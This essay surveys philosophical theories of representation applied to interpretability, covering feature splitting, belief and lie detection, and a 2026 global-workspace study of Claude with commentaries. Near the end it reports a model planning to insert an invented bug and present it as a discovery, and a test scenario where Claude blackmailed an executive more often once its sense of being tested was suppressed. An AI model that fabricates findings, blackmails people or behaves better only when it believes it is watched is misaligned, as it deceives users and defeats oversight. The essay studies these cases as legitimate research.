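Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to decide how many items its dictionary will have. Suppose a small dictionary for an image model has one item that responds to apples. A larger dictionary for the same model might have one item for red apples and another for green, and an even larger one might separate whole apples from sliced ones. This is called *feature splitting*, where "feature" means an item in the dictionary.

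The training penalty can cause splitting even when the model doesn't change. Suppose the arrow for apples is (1, 0), the arrow for red is (0, 1) and the arrow for green is (0, −1). A red apple's activation is then (1, 1) and a green apple's is (1, −1). If the dictionary has one item for each arrow, rebuilding either activation takes two items at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A single item that points in the red apple's direction, (0.71, 0.71), can rebuild that apple's activation at a strength of 1.41. Training penalises total strength, so a dictionary with spare capacity tends to gain an item for each colour of apple, and may lose the one for apples in general.

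According to Williams and colleagues, researchers often treat splitting as a problem because they assume a network has one correct set of parts. One survey they quote describes the goal as finding "the true, disentangled features", and another expresses the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints". On this assumption, at most one of the three dictionaries can be right.

Biologists study ecosystems, animals, organs and cells without making the same assumption, and an explanation at one level often fits inside an explanation at another. For example, a neuron's firing is a single step in an account of a brain circuit, and a physiologist can explain that step by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues recommend this attitude, which philosophers call *explanatory pluralism*, for studying networks. They would judge a division by how well it supports prediction,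 intervention and causal understanding for a particular purpose. An engineer who wants a model to stop mentioning apples could use the coarse item, but someone investigating why the model mistakes green apples for limes would need the finer ones.

Pluralism changes how researchers study a network, because they have to choose a purpose before they choose a dictionary. But it doesn't make every division acceptable. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders spread a single smooth curve over many partly redundant dictionary items. There is no reason to think that each of these items does its own job, as the cells of an organ do. A pluralist still has to intervene on the items to find out whether they do, and some dictionaries may work badly for every purpose.

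### What would show that a model lied

Labels for dictionary items usually name a thing or a property, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers argued for *propositional interpretability*, which would also identify *propositions* (whole claims that can be true or false, such as that Paris is the capital of France) and a system's *attitude* to each one. The attitude matters because believing that the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire. Chalmers's long-term goal is a running log of a system's attitudes.

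Lying shows why a theory of representation might matter to the study of networks. Philosophers usually define lying as making a false statement that one doesn't believe. A railway's chatbot might tell a passenger that the 9:15 train is on time even though the timetable in its prompt shows that it is late. A probe for lateness would probably respond, but it might also respond if only the 9:40 were late.

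Researchers could look for the proposition by comparing prompts in which the 9:15 is late and the 9:40 is on time with prompts that reverse the two. Both kinds contain the same concepts, so a state that distinguishes them must also encode which train is late. Researchers could look for the attitude by keeping the proposition the same and changing its status. In one prompt the timetable shows that the 9:15 is late, and in another the passenger asks for a story in which it is late.

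The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, whose earlier truth probes had failed on negated sentences, went on to propose four standards for calling a state a belief. The examples here apply them to the chatbot:

| Standard | What researchers would check |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state marks claims as true when the model has good evidence for them. |
| Coherence | If it marks "the 9:15 is late" as true, it marks "the 9:15 is on time" as false. |
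| Uniformity | The same kind of state works for timetables, geography and arithmetic. |
| Use | Changing the state changes what the model does, in a way that fits the claim. |

Herrmann and Levinstein treat these standards as matters of degree. The more fully a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

The standard of use is the hardest to apply to lying, because a liar's statement doesn't reflect what the liar believes. Researchers would need a second task in which the chatbot has no reason to mislead, such as planning the passenger's connection. If switching the state from "late" to "on time" changes the connection it recommends, the chatbot was using that state. Deception also requires an intention to cause a false belief, so researchers might check whether the chatbot still says "on time" to a passenger who can see the departure board.

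Philosophical criticism of this kind has already affected experiments. Williams and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark responded to Levinstein and Herrmann by building new datasets and by intervening on activations to check that the model used what their probes had found. A careful statistician might have asked for tests on negated sentences anyway, but the demand for evidence that the model uses the information comes more directly from theories of belief.

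### What comparisons of activations can miss

Researchers often compare whole activations rather than testing one property at a time. They measure how far apart a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, and check whether another network, or a brain, has a similar pattern of distances. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann described a bias that affects such comparisons. They trained networks to compute several properties of each input, on tasks designed to make the properties equally important. The networks learned them equally well, but the simpler properties accounted for much more of the variation in the activations.

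Three invented networks show how this can mislead. Network A reports a simple property $s$ and a complex property $c$, each of which is either 1 or −1, and its activation is $(3s, c)$. Network B reports only the simple property, with the activation $(3s, 0)$. Network C reports only the complex one, with the activation $(0, c)$. There are four possible inputs and therefore six pairs, two for each row of this table:

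| The two inputs differ in | Squared distance in A | Squared distance in B | Squared distance in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple property | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| The complex property | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 40 | 36 | 4 |

Across the six pairs, A's distances correlate at more than 0.99 with B's and at −0.41 with C's, so A looks almost identical to B and quite unlike C, even though it performs both their tasks in full. The simple property accounts for 90% of the variance in A's activations, but a later layer can read either property just by checking whether a number is positive. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness because they minimise squared error, so one that left out the complex property would lose only 10% of the variance.

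A researcher who thinks representation depends on how the network uses an activation has no reason to expect the largest part of the activation to be the most important, and would intervene on a small part before dismissing it. But it took an experiment to show that training gives simple properties a larger part of the activation.

### A global workspace in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) provides a fuller test, because its hypotheses come from a theory of the human mind. That theory is *global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. It holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and without awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which all the processors can read. People can then talk about that information, hold it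 in mind and reason with it. The theory therefore sorts representations by which processes have access to them. The paper takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

The researchers first looked for activations that a model is ready to put into words, and then tested whether these also had the other properties of a workspace. They built a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It measures how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, would affect the last layer's activation at that token and every later token $t'$. The average of these effects over a thousand prompts is the matrix

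$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

Multiplying it by $W_U$, the weights that turn the last activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, gives one direction per token. Adding the direction for "spider" to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point. In a particular prompt, activity related to spiders might mainly make the model output "8", but averaging over many prompts should mostly cancel out such special uses. The *J-space* consists of the activations one can build by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

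In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens's readout at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of cases across 50 such questions.

The researchers also returned to character counting. When Claude continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude has and uses the count in both cases, so both could meet Harding's conditions for a representation. Workspace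 theory adds a distinction between information that serves one routine process and information that the model can also report.

The J-space is a small part of each activation, and for a typical concept it contained only 6–7% of the variance in the concept's vector. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a member of some category and name it, swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Swapping the rest did so only 5% of the time, even though the researchers scaled both changes to the same size.

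That contrast partly follows from the method, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output. The results for reasoning are more convincing. In two-step questions like the one about the spider, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

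In a broader test, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment. Anthropic's summary for general readers makes the broader claim that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", and lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. But on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge without answer options, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

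### What the theory contributed

Anthropic also published three invited commentaries as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of workspace theory, wrote the first. They were pleased with the results, but in their first draft they objected that the researchers had not demonstrated *ignition*. In people, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness either sets off a large, sustained brain response or dies away, with little in between.

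The published paper tests this by completing sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The lens also starts to give meaningful readouts at this point. Because the measurement didn't use the lens, it is some evidence that the boundary found with the lens is real.

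Another experiment was based on a test that psychologists use to separate deliberate control from automatic responses. Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country that the passage implied or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked for the implied country. But it made Claude about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different one. So Claude seems to need that early representation to avoid giving the obvious answer, but not to give it.

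Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences between transformers and the brain, whose workspace relies on signals that circulate between regions. A transformer passes each activation through its layers only once, although it can build on text it has already generated.

In the second commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace that connects separate modules, as the theory describes. They think the paper provides strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. The paper says that it does not show that the rest of the model consists of separate modules.

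In the third, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts that the J-lens finds a kind of working memory but calls the comparison with a global workspace the least interesting claim. He explains the working memory without any theory of consciousness. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2, a model has to store the 7 somewhere between layers. If many later parts of the model might need a stored result, it is efficient for them all to read it from one consistent direction.

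Nanda's team repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The tests with several languages worked. In the two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the unspoken concept, so the team could not confirm that the concept was a separate step. The tests on arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed, and Nanda thinks mistakes by his team or the weaker model may be the reason. Anthropic chose all the commentators, so less sympathetic critics may be missing.

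The J-lens also produces unstructured lists of words, a problem that workspace theory did nothing to prevent. "Fake" was one of the top words while Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had made up. It was also a top word when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to insert an invented bug into code and present it as a discovery. In the first case the model seems to have judged that something was fake, and in the second it seems to have been planning a fake. The word alone doesn't show this difference in proposition and attitude, which is the kind Chalmers wants researchers to look for. Butlin and colleagues suggest that the model's true workspace may have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to.

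The same gap makes one of the paper's safety experiments hard to interpret. In a scenario that tempts Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13, and the share of runs in which Claude wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Claude may have behaved differently because it no longer believed it was in a test. Nanda points out that the intervention may simply have stopped it from writing words like "fake", which would itself affect what it did next. A follow-up based on Herrmann and Levinstein's standards would test whether the same state affects decisions that don't depend on writing those words.

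### The case for doing without a theory

Interpretability researchers made much of their progress without agreeing on what a representation is. They found the board state encoded inside Othello-GPT and the days of the week encoded as a circle, while using "feature" in several senses. Unlike the psychologists who argued about mental images, they can test a guess directly on the system. Nanda's argument about working memory also suggests that thinking about computation can replace some of the theory.

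One reply is that every researcher already works with a theory. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a researcher who takes a successful linear probe as proof of representation has already assumed that predicting a property is enough, and that the network encodes it linearly. They also apply David Marr's three levels for explaining a system: its goal, its representations and algorithm, and its physical implementation. Calling a trained network's activations its representations and its whole calculation its algorithm explains nothing until someone works out which properties the activations encode and which steps the network carries out.

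This shows that researchers can't avoid assumptions, but not that a philosopher's assumptions lead to better experiments. Richmond's argument that talk of representation helps scientists decide what to look for doesn't show this either, because a rough idea of representation may help them as much as a precise one.

Williams and colleagues' best evidence comes from the study of introspection. Early experiments tested only whether language models' reports about themselves were accurate. The philosopher Robert Long objected that models have learned a lot about systems like themselves from text, so they could give accurate reports without any access to their own states. He then worked with interpretability researchers on a stricter test of whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. In later experiments at Anthropic, researchers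 added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Lederman and Mahowald argued that the results showed only that models could detect a change, not that they had direct access to which concept had been added.

A sceptic could call these ordinary controls that any good reviewer might request, and Williams and colleagues admit that interpretability papers that draw on philosophy are still exceptions. The workspace experiments are harder to dismiss. Researchers mixed two countries' input vectors and asked a model to avoid an obvious answer because a theory of human minds had made such tests standard. Nanda's argument implies that a model will store intermediate results, but it gives no particular reason to run either test.
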